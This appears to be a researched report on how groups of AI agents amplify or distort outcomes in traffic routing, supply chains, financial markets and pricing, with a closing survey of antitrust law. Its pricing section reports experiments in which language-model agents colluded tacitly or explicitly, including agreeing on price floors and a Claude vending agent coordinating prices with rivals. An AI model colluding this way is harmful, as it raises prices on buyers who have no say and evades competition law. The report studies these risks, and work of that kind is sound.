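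### What New York's toll changed

A toll makes drivers pay for the delay they cause others. When 500 cars use Pigou's narrow road, one more car adds 0.06 minutes to each of their trips, or 30 minutes in total. If the city charges a toll that drivers consider worth 30 minutes, the 30-minute trip on the narrow road plus the toll is equivalent to the 60-minute trip on the wide road, and an even split becomes an equilibrium. Each assistant can keep recommending the best route for its own driver. But the toll itself leaves drivers no better off than before, when every trip took 60 minutes, because the city collects the whole gain. Drivers benefit only if the city spends the money on something they value.

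New York's toll is much cruder. Since January 2025, most cars have paid $9 to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street during the day. The charge is 75% lower at night and higher for trucks. Taxis pay 75 cents a trip and ride services such as Uber $1.50. *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2026) uses Google Maps data to compare traffic speeds in New York with an estimate of what they would have been without the toll, based on other large US cities.

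Speeds inside the zone rose by 11%. The gain was 15% in the first four months and 10% afterwards, probably because some drivers came back when they learned that the roads were faster. Cook and colleagues found little evidence of slowdowns anywhere, though many economists had been unsure whether the toll would push traffic onto roads just outside the zone. On roads where at least 80% of drivers were going to or from the zone, speeds rose by 6.4%. A driver who gives up a trip to Manhattan also frees space in the tunnel and on the highway leading to it. Drivers who pay no toll make far more trips than those who do, so their small gains add up to most of the total benefit.

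According to SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026), fewer vehicles now enter the zone than in the first year, but other measures of speed conflict. The city's yellow-taxi speed indicator has fallen, while the state's before-and-after figures have risen. Neither shows what speeds would have been without the toll. Roadworks or a busier economy could slow traffic even if the toll kept it faster than it would otherwise be, so the comparison with other cities is the better guide. However, Google employees co-wrote that study, and it depends on Google's data.

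Ambulances may have the most to gain from less traffic. King (2026) reports in *NYC Congestion Pricing Cut EMS Response Times By Over A Minute* that New York's congestion toll cut emergency response times by more than a minute. Kessler (2026) gives a smaller estimate of up to a minute in *A Congestion Pricing Victory Lap*, even though he writes for a group that supports the toll. The toll affected pollution less than supporters or opponents expected. Warren (2026) writes in *Congestion pricing hasn’t changed much about NYC’s air quality, city report finds* that the city's health department found little change overall and no increase near major highways outside the zone, such as the Cross Bronx Expressway, where opponents had predicted dirtier air.

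### Tolls, varied advice and shared data

The toll raised speeds in the zone much more than Google's trial did on its targeted segments. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the toll applied to nearly every car that entered, while the trial changed fewer than one trip in 50. But a toll also makes some people stop driving, whereas advice can only move cars to another road or another time, and no other road is better if every road is full.

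Varied advice costs nothing to collect and, unlike a $9 charge, can change every few minutes. It also doesn't need to put the group first in every case. In *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*, Çolak, Lima and González (2016) simulated a central routing scheme and found that giving moderate weight to the common good was enough to save significant time. *An LLM-Powered Cooperative Framework for Large-Scale Multi-Vehicle Navigation* (2025) describes a system in which language models coordinate many vehicles. In a simulation of New York, the worst hotspots were less congested under this system than when each car took the shortest path. The shortest path is a low standard for comparison, since commercial apps already account for traffic.

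Reducing average travel time can conflict with an assistant's loyalty to its user. In Braess's example, the best overall plan gives 500 drivers a 45-minute trip and the other 3,500 a trip of 67.5 minutes. An assistant that knows about the fast route but sends its user on the slow one is not pursuing that user's interests that day. It could rotate the routes among users, so that a daily commuter got the fast one one day in eight. The commuter would then average 64.7 minutes instead of 80, and might agree to this in advance if well informed. A visitor who drives through once would have less reason to agree. Google's trial largely avoided the conflict by diverting drivers only when the alternative took about as long, but this also limits how much traffic an app can move.

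Sharing data is the cheapest remedy but the least certain to help. Telling apps about a closed bridge saves drivers a wasted trip, but telling them about a quiet lane may create the jam shown in the Braess table. The city therefore most needs to share its priorities, such as which streets should carry no through traffic and which hospital entrances must stay clear. Google's trial shows that an app can discourage drivers from using chosen segments, and a city could supply the list. In return, the city could ask for the speed data it needs to judge its own tolls, instead of relying on data from taxis.

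An app has little reason to accept such a list if its rivals don't, because its users would get slower routes. A law could bind all of them, but it may not last. In France, a decree of August 2022 required navigation apps to show each trip's environmental impact and to offer a motorway route driven 20 km/h slower. *Vos trajets avec Waze et Google Maps sont-ils vraiment plus longs ?* (Pujol, 2026) reports that France's highest administrative court annulled the decree a year later, after a challenge from Coyote, a company that sells driving alerts.

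## How supply chains and trading systems amplify small changes

Mistakes in a supply chain carry over from one order to the next, because a crate that a shop ordered needlessly on Monday is still on the shelf on Wednesday. Small changes in what customers buy can also grow as they pass from company to company. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* describes how managers at Procter & Gamble noticed that shop sales of Pampers nappies varied only moderately, while distributors' orders varied surprisingly widely. The managers called this the *bullwhip effect*.

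### How a sensible order becomes a swing

Suppose a shop sells about 100 crates of yoghurt a day. Each evening its assistant averages the last five days' sales and orders enough to bring the stock, including crates already on the way, up to twice that average. One day the shop sells 110 crates. The average rises from 100 to 102, so the target stock rises from 200 to 204. The assistant orders 110 crates to replace what the shop sold and four more to reach the new target. Five days later the busy day drops out of the average, and the assistant orders only 96.

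The wholesaler sees an order for 114 crates and cannot tell that four of them are an adjustment. If the wholesaler, the distributor and the factory all use the same rule as the shop, ten extra sales lead to 14 extra crates in the shop's order, about 20 in the wholesaler's, 27 in the distributor's and 38 in the factory's production.

Chen, Drezner and colleagues, in *The Bullwhip Effect*, calculated how much the swings grow. Let *p* be the number of days in the average, and let the target stock be *L* times average daily sales. Each order then equals (1 + *L*/*p*) times the latest day's sales, minus *L*/*p* times the sales *p* days earlier. If sales on different days are independent and equally variable, the variance of the orders, divided by the variance of sales, is

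(1 + *L*/*p*)² + (*L*/*p*)² = 1 + 2*L*/*p* + 2*L*²/*p*²

With *L* = 2 and *p* = 5, this is 1 + 0.8 + 0.32 = 2.12, so the orders have more than twice the variance of sales. The formula gives a minimum, because a shop that also adjusts its safety stock to recent volatility can cause larger swings.

In this model, an order placed at the end of day *t* arrives at the start of day *t* + *L*. If *L* is 2, Monday evening's order arrives on Wednesday morning. This is easy to misread as a one-day wait because there is only one full day in between, but setting *L* to 1 would give 1.48 instead of 2.12.

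A shop that never changed its target would order exactly what it sold and would not amplify changes in sales, but it would run short if sales rose permanently. Averaging over 20 days instead of five reduces the ratio to 1.22, but the shop then takes longer to notice a lasting change.

Without shared sales data, each company forecasts from the orders it receives, and the ratios multiply. If every company sees what customers buy, the delays add up instead. The table uses *L* = 2 and *p* = 5 for every company.

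| Company | Variance of its orders if it sees only its customer's orders (at least) | Variance if everyone sees the shop's sales |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Wholesaler | 4.49 | 3.88 |
| Distributor | 9.53 | 6.28 |
| Factory | 20.2 | 9.32 |

Sharing customer demand data more than halves the variance at the factory, but the bullwhip effect remains, as *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain* also concludes.

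Besides forecasting, companies amplify changes in demand by ordering in large batches, stocking up during price promotions and exaggerating their needs when they expect a shortage, much as Alder did when asking for a third dock slot. But real companies amplify much less than the table suggests. Bray and Mendelson studied 4,689 public US companies from 1974 to 2008 and found that about two-thirds amplified demand. The average amplification across all the companies was 15.8% of total demand variability. Their quarterly figures may hide swings that cancel out within a few weeks, and some companies deliberately smooth their orders.

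### AI agents in the beer game

Business schools have taught the bullwhip effect since the 1960s with the *beer game*. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they decide how much to order, and they pay for unsold stock and for orders they can't yet fill. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and goods take weeks to arrive. Players often forget what they have already ordered and order it again.

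*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) replaced the four players with language-model agents and compared them with more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played under the same conditions. Agents running GPT-5 mini incurred costs 33% lower than the student teams did, and agents running Qwen-3 4B, a very small open model, incurred costs 77% lower. With shared data and spending limits, the best set-up's costs were 80% lower. Older models without help incurred roughly double the students' costs.

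Students are a weak standard, however, because a simple formula can beat human players. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) compares newer models with a textbook rule that restores stock to a fixed target and a rule that imitates people. In its version of the game, an importer replaces the distributor and receives goods through a port that a typhoon may close. The middle column shows the cost of 40 days with no warning and no closure.

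| Who places the orders | Cost in normal weather | Average change in cost from typhoon warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook rule | 593 | −2 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 618 | +17 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 686 | +26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 852 | +62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,051 | +169 |
| Human-like rule | 1,284 | −6 |

All four models did better than the human-like rule in normal weather but worse than the textbook rule. The models ran at low reasoning effort, so they might do better at a higher setting.

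The warnings gave a 50% chance that the port would close for three days, and a later update changed this to 70% or 30%. The best response was for the importer alone to add about three units of stock, which saved around 1% across 1,000 simulated demand patterns. In the Sol, Opus and Sonnet chains, all four companies stocked up, including the retailer and wholesaler, which the port doesn't supply directly. This can leave the importer worse prepared, because its customers take its stock before the port closes. When the update raised the chance of closure, the Opus agents together ordered 47 extra units during the warning period, compared with 14 under the textbook rule with a buffer for the expected shortage.

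On average, the warnings didn't reduce any model's costs, even when the port closed. But the models faced only ten demand patterns, and the cost increases for Terra and Sol could be due to chance.

The agents in both studies shared the goal of keeping the whole chain's costs low. *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) scored each company separately, which is closer to a real supply chain. With three small models, the variance of the retailer's orders was 7–25 times that of customer demand. For the supplier, the last company in the chain, the ratio was 13–179. This happened mainly because agents ran down their stock and then ordered in bulk, although a small order cost no more per unit than a large one. Agents using two of the models ordered nothing in 39–60% of their decisions. A program that simply passed on each order it received caused almost no amplification, except when a fire stopped the supplier's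 production.

### The same chain on another day

An average can also hide how unpredictable these agents are. When Amar reran games with the same customer demand and the same model, GPT-6 Luna, the supplier's amplification in one game changed from 8 to 134, with no technical failures affecting either run. Amar used only three demand patterns, which were too few to tell reliably how the fire changed each model's behaviour.

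Long and colleagues found the same problem over 30 identical games. The GPT-5 mini chain cost 3,927 on average, but 8,644 in its worst game. The retailer's orders hardly differed between games, but orders varied more at each step up the chain. This happened even when customers bought exactly four units every week, so the agents caused the swings.

Sampling each decision 100 times and using the most common answer didn't help, which suggests that the model's ordering errors were systematic, not just random. If a model tends to ignore goods already on the way, most of its 100 answers will ignore them too.

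Limiting each agent's total spending reduced costs by 25% with GPT-5 mini and 41% with Llama 4 Maverick. For Qwen-3 4B, the paper reports a saving of 3% in one place and 22% in another without explaining the difference. The limit prevents an agent that has run out of stock from placing an enormous order, but too tight a limit would also block a sensible response to a real rise in demand.

Training cut the Qwen chain's average cost from 1,585 to 952 when one shared model learned from all four roles, but the chain did worse than it had without training when each role had its own model and learned only from its own costs. Long and colleagues attribute the worse result to the lack of system-wide feedback. But the shared model's training also judged each decision by the costs of the company that made it, so the focus on individual costs can't by itself explain the difference. Combining experience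 from all four roles in one model may have mattered more, and competing companies would find that hard to arrange.

### What a coordinator should share

Long and colleagues also added a coordinator that could see the whole chain. It placed no orders but passed selected information to the agents. Telling every agent what customers were buying that week reduced costs by 18% with GPT-5 mini, 25% with Llama 4 Maverick and 7% with Qwen-3 4B.

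More information sometimes made the agents perform worse. A five-week sales history with an analysis of its volatility reduced GPT-4o mini's costs by 69%, but the more advanced models did worse with it than with the current week's figure alone. Information about stock and goods in transit often increased the swings. The typhoon warnings, which were accurate and went to every company, had a similar effect because most of the agents overreacted to them.

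Voluntary sharing doesn't guarantee stable orders either. Amar's agents had a public message board, and most of their messages reported their own orders, stock or forecasts. Orders still swung widely, though they might have swung more without the board, which Amar did not test.

### Why companies keep their sales figures private

In the variance table, the retailer's figure is 2.12 with or without sharing. All the direct benefit goes to companies further up the chain, while the retailer gives away information that others can use against it. In the supply-contract bargaining described earlier, for example, a buyer did not want the seller to know that demand was high.

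Suppose sharing a shop's sales data would save its wholesaler $300 a week. The data would also reveal that the shop's yoghurt is selling well, and the wholesaler would use this to charge the shop $100 a week more. The two companies together would still gain $300, because the $100 only moves from one to the other. But the shop would lose $100, so it would keep its figures private. The wholesaler could offer to pay $150 a week for the data, which would leave both better off. The wholesaler would then need a way to check the figures, because a shop that feared a shortage could exaggerate its sales to get a larger share of the stock.

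The data may also reach competitors. A wholesaler that learns about a shop's sales may change the prices it offers to other shops, which can then infer those sales from the new prices. Lode Li showed in *Information Sharing in a Supply Chain with Horizontal Competition* (2002) that both this leak and the manufacturer's response to the data discourage competing retailers from sharing demand data. An assistant that published its shop's sales to steady the whole chain could therefore be acting against the shop's interests.

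### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Automated trading can amplify a change within seconds. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply and then mostly recovered in about half an hour. Staff of two US regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

The crash began with the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Traders were already nervous that day, and there were fewer buyers than usual. The timeline below draws on TraderPlanet's extracts from the official report and FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

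| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | A mutual fund company began an automated sale of 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:32–2:45 | The program sold about 35,000 contracts. Long-term investors together sold about 80,000 and bought only about 50,000 |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's safety system paused E-mini trading for five seconds |
| After the pause | More buyers appeared, and the E-mini began to recover, followed by a large fund that tracks the same index |
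| 2:51 | The program stopped selling, several minutes into the recovery |

The selling program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. That afternoon, high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were passing the same contracts back and forth, so high volume did not mean there were plenty of buyers, as it usually does. In the 14 seconds before the trading pause, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, the official report found.

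This trading made the program sell faster. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders resell those 900 contracts ten times, they add 9,000 to the volume. With the other trading unchanged, the volume is at least 19,000, and the program then sells about 1,700. The same company had earlier made a sale of the same size that took account of price and time, and that sale lasted more than five hours.

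A second crisis began in individual shares at about 2:45. Many automated traders stopped when prices moved abnormally. This was sensible for each of them, but it left few serious offers to buy or sell. Some of the remaining orders were at prices their owners had never expected anyone to accept. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at least 60% away from recent prices, some at a penny or less and others at up to $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

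*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) uses the term *accidental steering* for cases where several agents together change a system in a way that at least one of them did not anticipate. The flash crash fits this description, but deliberate manipulation may also have contributed. US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, over fake sell orders in the E-mini market, and he pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016.

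### What a pause can and cannot do

A *circuit breaker* is a rule that halts trading when prices move too far or too fast. The five-second pause in 2010 interrupted the rapid reselling and gave other buyers time to place orders. Prices might have recovered anyway, but the timing suggests the pause helped. US exchanges have since added limits for individual shares. They also halt the whole stock market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%, which happened four times in March 2020.

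A circuit breaker can also encourage panic, because traders may rush to sell before it halts trading. China introduced one in January 2016 that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. It closed the market on two of its first four trading days, and the regulator then suspended it.

Supply chains are harder to pause than markets. An operator could hold any order more than three times its usual size until a person checked it, a check similar to the spending limits in the beer game. But halting all orders would leave shops without food, and trucks already on the road would keep arriving.

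Official work on newer AI in trading has mostly covered its possible effects. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar models or data could take similar positions and make a shock worse by acting alike. No official investigation seems to have found that language-model traders caused a market crash.

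### When every assistant makes the same choice

Assistants that all respond to the same news in the same way can cause a sudden swing even if they don't react to one another. Suppose two wholesalers, North and South, each supply 100 shops, with one crate a day going to each shop. North cuts its price by 1%. Each assistant at South's shops would switch suppliers after one in five such price cuts.

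If the assistants decide independently, about 20 shops switch from South to North each time, and almost never more than 30. If they all run the same model with the same instructions, usually no shop switches, but one time in five all 100 do. North keeps 130 crates ready, which is nearly always enough when the assistants decide independently. When all 100 shops switch together, North gets orders for 200 crates and cannot fill 70 of them, while South has 100 crates of yoghurt that nobody has ordered.

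Even a weak tendency to act alike matters in a large group. If *n* assistants each switch with probability *q*, and the correlation between any two decisions is ρ, the variance of the number that switch is

*nq*(1 − *q*)[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

Here *n* is 100 and *q* is 0.2. With no correlation, the standard deviation is 4 shops. A correlation of 0.1 raises it to 13, and perfect correlation to 40. The average is 20 shops in every case, so North could study one assistant's record for years without seeing the danger.

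The surge also moves up the supply chain. If North uses the five-day rule from the first example and orders enough to cover all the demand, it orders 240 crates instead of 100. Its distributor, using the same rule, then orders 296. If South matches the price the next day and its old customers return, North and its distributor will both have ordered too much.

Anthropic has found cases of agents acting alike. When 30 agents running the same model started work on a game at the same time, 18 gave their development branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When researchers asked a swarm of agents to make something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to each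 other.

These agents had nearly identical instructions and histories. Anthropic expects more variety in real use, where agents have different backgrounds and don't all run Claude, but it still expects them to act more alike than people would in the same situation. The typhoon experiment gives some support to that expectation. Its agents had different roles and saw different stock levels, yet in three of the four chains every company responded to the warning by stocking up. But all the agents in each chain ran the same model, so the experiment doesn't show how much a mixture of models would help.

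Similar assistants are also poor checks on one another. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* points out that when reviewers built on the same model agree, they may all be wrong in the same way. If North's assistant recommends a reckless order, a second copy of the same model may well approve it.

Testing a small group of AI agents may not show how a larger group will behave. City St George's, a London university, describes a 2026 study in which a group's behaviour could change qualitatively as it grew. The researchers recommend testing a range of group sizes and suggest mixed groups of models as a next step.

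In the meantime, North could limit the lower price to the first 30 new orders a day. That would protect its stock, but the shops' assistants would race to order first, and the yoghurt would go to the shops with the fastest assistants.

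## Pricing assistants that stop competing

When the wholesaler North cut its price, it gained extra customers only until South matched the cut a day later. If South's assistant can match a cut within a minute, North gains almost nothing, and both wholesalers earn less on every crate. An assistant that pursues North's profit will therefore not cut the price, and South's assistant will do the same. The shops pay more, although neither assistant has done anything its principal would object to.

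This is *tacit collusion*: the sellers keep prices high without exchanging a message, at the expense of buyers who have no say in it.

### When a high price holds

Suppose three carriers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, offer the same trucking service, and each load costs them $10 to carry. Shippers send 90 loads a week, always choose the cheapest carrier, and will pay up to $40 a load. Carriers that tie for the lowest price share the loads equally. If the carriers competed for only one week, they would undercut each other until the price was about $10 and nobody made a profit.

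If all three charge $40, each carries 30 loads and makes $900 a week. If Alder charges $39.99 instead, it gets all 90 loads and makes about $2,700 that week. But suppose Birch and Cedar then charge $10 for good, so that Alder never makes a profit again. Let δ be Alder's discount factor, the value today of a dollar that arrives next week. Staying at $40 is worth

900 + 900δ + 900δ² + … = 900/(1 − δ)

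Alder has no reason to undercut if staying at $40 is worth at least $2,700, which requires a discount factor δ of at least 2/3. Staying is worth $9,000 when δ is 0.9, but only $1,800 when δ is 0.5, so Alder undercuts in the second case.

The same reasoning works for *n* equal sellers who could make a total profit of *M* each week. Each can have *M*/*n* every week or nearly all of *M* once, so the high price holds if *M*/(*n*(1 − δ)) ≥ *M*, or

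δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

Two sellers need a discount factor of at least 0.5, five need 0.8 and ten need 0.9.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends a condition of this kind to two sellers who may fail to notice a price cut. The three carriers may also miss a price cut if discounts are secret. If the others detect Alder's cut only half the time, Alder can expect to keep half the value of future cooperation after cheating, so the required discount factor rises from 2/3 to 0.8.

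Sellers are usually patient enough to sustain a high price. With weekly prices and an interest rate of 10% a year, δ is about 0.998, which in theory is enough for more than 500 sellers to do so. It is harder for them to settle on the same high price without talking, and to trust each other to keep it. Charging $10 every week is also an equilibrium. The theory shows which outcomes can last, but not which one a particular set of sellers will reach (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026, *How language model agents reshape price competition*).

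### Learning programs and German petrol stations

Before language models, most experiments used *Q-learning*, in which a program tries different prices, keeps updating an estimate of the long-term profit from each, and gradually settles on the best. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) found that such programs consistently learned to charge high prices without communicating. If one cut its price, the other punished it with a temporary price cut of its own, and then both gradually returned to the high price.

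Critics suspected that the programs had not tried enough alternatives to discover that undercutting is profitable. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that programs that explore at random learn genuinely collusive strategies. But other learning methods often behave differently. Bichler and colleagues tested seven in markets where the cheapest seller gets every customer, and most pairs ended up near the competitive price. Pairs that learned only from their own profits typically took about 600,000 rounds to get there, or 68 years at one price change an hour.

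The best evidence from a real market concerns German petrol stations, which began to adopt pricing software widely in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations had adopted it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set their prices. Harrington (2024) quotes their main finding that profit margins rose only at stations with local competitors and, where there were two or three stations, only if all of them adopted the software. Their 2020 working paper put the rise at 28% where there were two stations and both adopted, but this figure predates the published revision.

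If the software had only been better at estimating demand, stations without competitors should have gained too, so the pattern suggests weaker competition. It doesn't show that the programs learned to collude on their own, because stations may have bought the same software from one supplier, and that supplier's design could have produced the high prices.

### What a few words in the prompt can do

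Language models don't need years of practice to stop competing. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for rival products over 300 rounds. Each product cost $1 to make. The competitive price was $1.47, and a single owner of both firms would have charged $1.92. The agents saw each other's past prices but could not exchange messages. They were told to maximise long-run profit, and nothing in the prompt suggested cooperation.

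The researchers tested two prompts. One repeated that the agent should avoid anything that "undermine[s] profitability", and the other mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Both led to prices above the competitive level. Agents with the second prompt charged $1.69 on average, while those with the first charged more, sometimes more than the single owner would. Yet agents with the first prompt could already state, when asked, that lower prices attract customers.

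To find out why, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the games and replaced an agent's written plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price rose by about 4 cents on average. A sentence about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. So plans to avoid a price war influence the agents' prices, though a single sentence explains only a small part of the gap.

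Prices stayed at $1.69 when the agents were told to value early profit more than later profit, although according to the formula for δ this instruction should have weakened collusion. The agents also mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often. The researchers suspect that mentioning the future, even to play it down, makes a model pay more attention to it.

GPT-4 is an old model, so Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt. The agents still did not compete, despite the newer model's better reasoning. The average price was $1.79, and the firms' combined profit was a little under halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels.

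### Price floors by the third round

Anthropic's researchers placed three to eight agents in a pricing game. Every agent paid the same wholesale price and had instructions to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. In the first round, one agent pointed out that they all had the same costs, so "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on price floors.

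The agents formed an ordinary cartel when they could communicate directly. After the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board, which Anthropic also counts as collusion. Matching prices are weak evidence of collusion by themselves, because sellers with the same costs would also charge the same price if they competed fiercely. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had reported how far the matched prices were above cost.

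Tangermann's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes a longer simulation in which a Claude model running a vending business also communicated with its competitors to coordinate prices. The model's instruction to maximise profit was unusually forceful, so a more moderate prompt might have had a different result.

### More sellers, and sellers that differ

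Keppo and colleagues tested how easily collusion breaks down, using a small open model based on DeepSeek-R1. They report that two patient agents charged 22% more than the competitive price, and five agents only 3% more. But they measured every group against the competitive price for two sellers. Extra sellers push the competitive price down, so this understates the collusion in larger groups. The table gives the correct benchmarks, calculated from the paper's demand formula.

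| Sellers | Price the agents charged | Competitive price | Monopoly price | How far the agents got from competitive to monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | $1.92 | 73% |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | $2.00 | 100% |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | $2.05 | 42% |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | $2.10 | 26% |

When there were three agents, they charged the full monopoly price. Collusion weakened with each additional seller, as economists would expect, but even with five the price was about 15% above the competitive level. The five agents never settled on a common price within 1,000 rounds. The 15% figure is based on the lowest price any of them charged in the final round, averaged over ten runs.

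Some differences between two sellers also reduced collusion. Prices were 10% above the competitive level, instead of 22%, when one agent was patient and the other considered only the current round. They were 7% above the competitive level when only one agent could see its rival's past prices. Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program produced prices 2–8% above that level and no stable collusion. A difference in model size had little effect, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed.

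Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, mixed models from different companies in markets with four sellers. Each model was its provider's cheapest, with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. Four Claude agents captured 79% of the extra profit available from collusion, four Gemini agents 72% and four DeepSeek agents 24%. Four GPT agents captured none because their prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that they lost too many customers, so buyers didn't benefit.

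Mixing models did not reliably restore competition. Markets with two Gemini agents were more collusive than the average of the two single-model markets they combined, while markets with two Claude agents were less so. Two GPT agents were enough to stop any market from settling. In the mixed markets, DeepSeek made the most money, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini did most to keep prices high, but its rivals charged a few cents less and took its customers. Similarly, when Fish and colleagues gave two GPT-4 agents different prompts, the agent with the undercutting prompt charged less and earned more.

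How a company connects a model to its market can matter as much as the model. Bichler and colleagues found that agents sustained high prices when they set one price every round and saw the full history of rivals' prices. Agents moved towards competitive prices when they received only a summary of their own profits and chose a mixture of prices for the next 25 rounds. When the two kinds of agent competed with each other, one sometimes held its price very high while the other charged slightly less, and both prices stayed well above cost.

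### How well the experiments match real markets

These markets are all simple, with demand that follows a fixed formula, no new sellers, and buyers who cannot bargain. Prices stayed high when Fish and colleagues made demand vary at random, and also when they gave one firm a better product. Nobody has tested the effect of new sellers as thoroughly, and a new carrier charging $30 could quickly force down a $40 price.

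The two patient agents in Keppo and colleagues' experiment settled on a high price after about 195 rounds, or roughly eight days at one price change an hour. The objection that collusion takes too long to learn applied to Q-learning but is weak now. Four agents could sustain collusion easily with some models but not with others, so the objection that it needs very few sellers is only partly right. However, the experiments provide little evidence about a marketplace with 50 sellers.

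Buyers' assistants could make collusion harder. In Lee's market, some buyers stay with a seller that charges more, because the products differ. A seller that undercuts the others therefore can't win every buyer, and four sellers need a discount factor of only about 0.56 to hold the monopoly price. If the products were identical and every buyer's assistant chose the cheapest, the sellers would need 0.75. However, the price comparisons that help buyers also help sellers notice when a rival cuts its price. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work by Affonso showing that platforms and sellers can each learn to exploit shopping assistants' biases without any agreement between them.

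Evidence from real sellers that use language models is still missing. Keppo and colleagues note that companies have adopted these tools too recently to provide much public data, although Delta Air Lines has announced that it uses generative AI to set some domestic fares. The laboratory results show that capable models can collude under ordinary instructions, and the evidence from petrol stations shows that pricing software can weaken competition in practice, but no study has yet shown both in one market.

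### The law in late 2026

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing, applies only when there is an agreement. The leading cases therefore concern competitors that share a pricing program, through which they can agree on prices without meeting.

RealPage sells software that recommends rents. The Justice Department alleged that the software used confidential information from competing landlords and that some of its features limited rent cuts. In November 2025 the department proposed a settlement. According to its *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the settlement would bar RealPage's software from using competitively sensitive information to set rents and require the company to redesign the features that allegedly limited rent cuts. RealPage would also accept a court-appointed monitor, according to *RealPage Reaches Settlement with DOJ Over Rent Collusion Case*.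 Multifamily Executive's *RealPage, DOJ Reach Settlement Over Revenue Management Software* reports that the company admitted no wrongdoing and would pay no penalty.

In its *Final Judgment* (2026) against Greystar, a landlord that used RealPage, the US District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina barred the company from using software that sets its rents with other landlords' nonpublic data or that was trained on such data. The ban has applied since April 2026 at the latest. Greystar may still use software that reads asking prices on public websites. One critic quoted by Common Dreams objected that fixing prices with public data is still price fixing.

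Appeals courts have ruled differently in two cases about hotels that used software from the same company, Cendyn. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim against hotels in Las Vegas, where the guests did not allege that the software passed confidential information between hotels. *AI演算法定價恐涉壟斷* (何, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Third Circuit allowed a claim against casino hotels in Atlantic City. Those guests alleged that the software combined the hotels' private data, and that the hotels followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time. The court found the claim plausible but has not decided whether it is true.

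Some states have gone further. California's Assembly Bill 325, which took effect in January 2026, covers pricing programs that two or more parties use and that draw on competitors' data, whether or not the data is public. It prohibits using such a program as part of a conspiracy or coercing others to adopt its prices, and it makes lawsuits easier to start. In October 2025, New York passed a law against rent-setting software that coordinates landlords. Neither law clearly covers two sellers whose separate assistants watch each other's public prices.

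Contact between competitors also matters under European law. Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibits agreements and "concerted practices", a looser form of coordination, and the European Commission's 2023 guidelines state that a firm cannot escape liability because an algorithm set its prices. Firms may still adapt independently to what their rivals do. Article 102 prohibits the abuse of a dominant position, which several firms can hold together. The Culled Criterion's *Article 102 Now Counts the Pricing Algorithm* (2026) reports that, under Commission guidelines adopted in September 2026, shared pricing algorithms can support a finding of collective dominance. Those guidelines concern practices that shut out competitors, so they do not make a high price illegal in itself.

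### Why tacit collusion is hard to prohibit

Suppose a regulator finds that Alder, Birch and Cedar all charge $40. They might be colluding tacitly, or their costs might have risen to $39. Even if the regulator knows that a load costs $10, it must decide what each carrier should have done differently. Ordering carriers to undercut each other would put the regulator in charge of prices, while ordering them never to respond to rivals would prevent normal competition, such as Alder matching Birch's discounts.

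A ban on threats would miss some of the problem. A *no-swap-regret* algorithm is one that, in hindsight, could not have earned more by replacing every use of one price with another. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) explains that two such algorithms always reach competitive prices once they settle, but one facing a different, harmless-looking program may not. A paper quoted in *More on algorithmic culture* describes two strategies without threats that still lead to nearly monopoly prices in equilibrium. One seller can draw its prices from a fixed mix, ignoring its rival, while the other learns what earns most against that mix.

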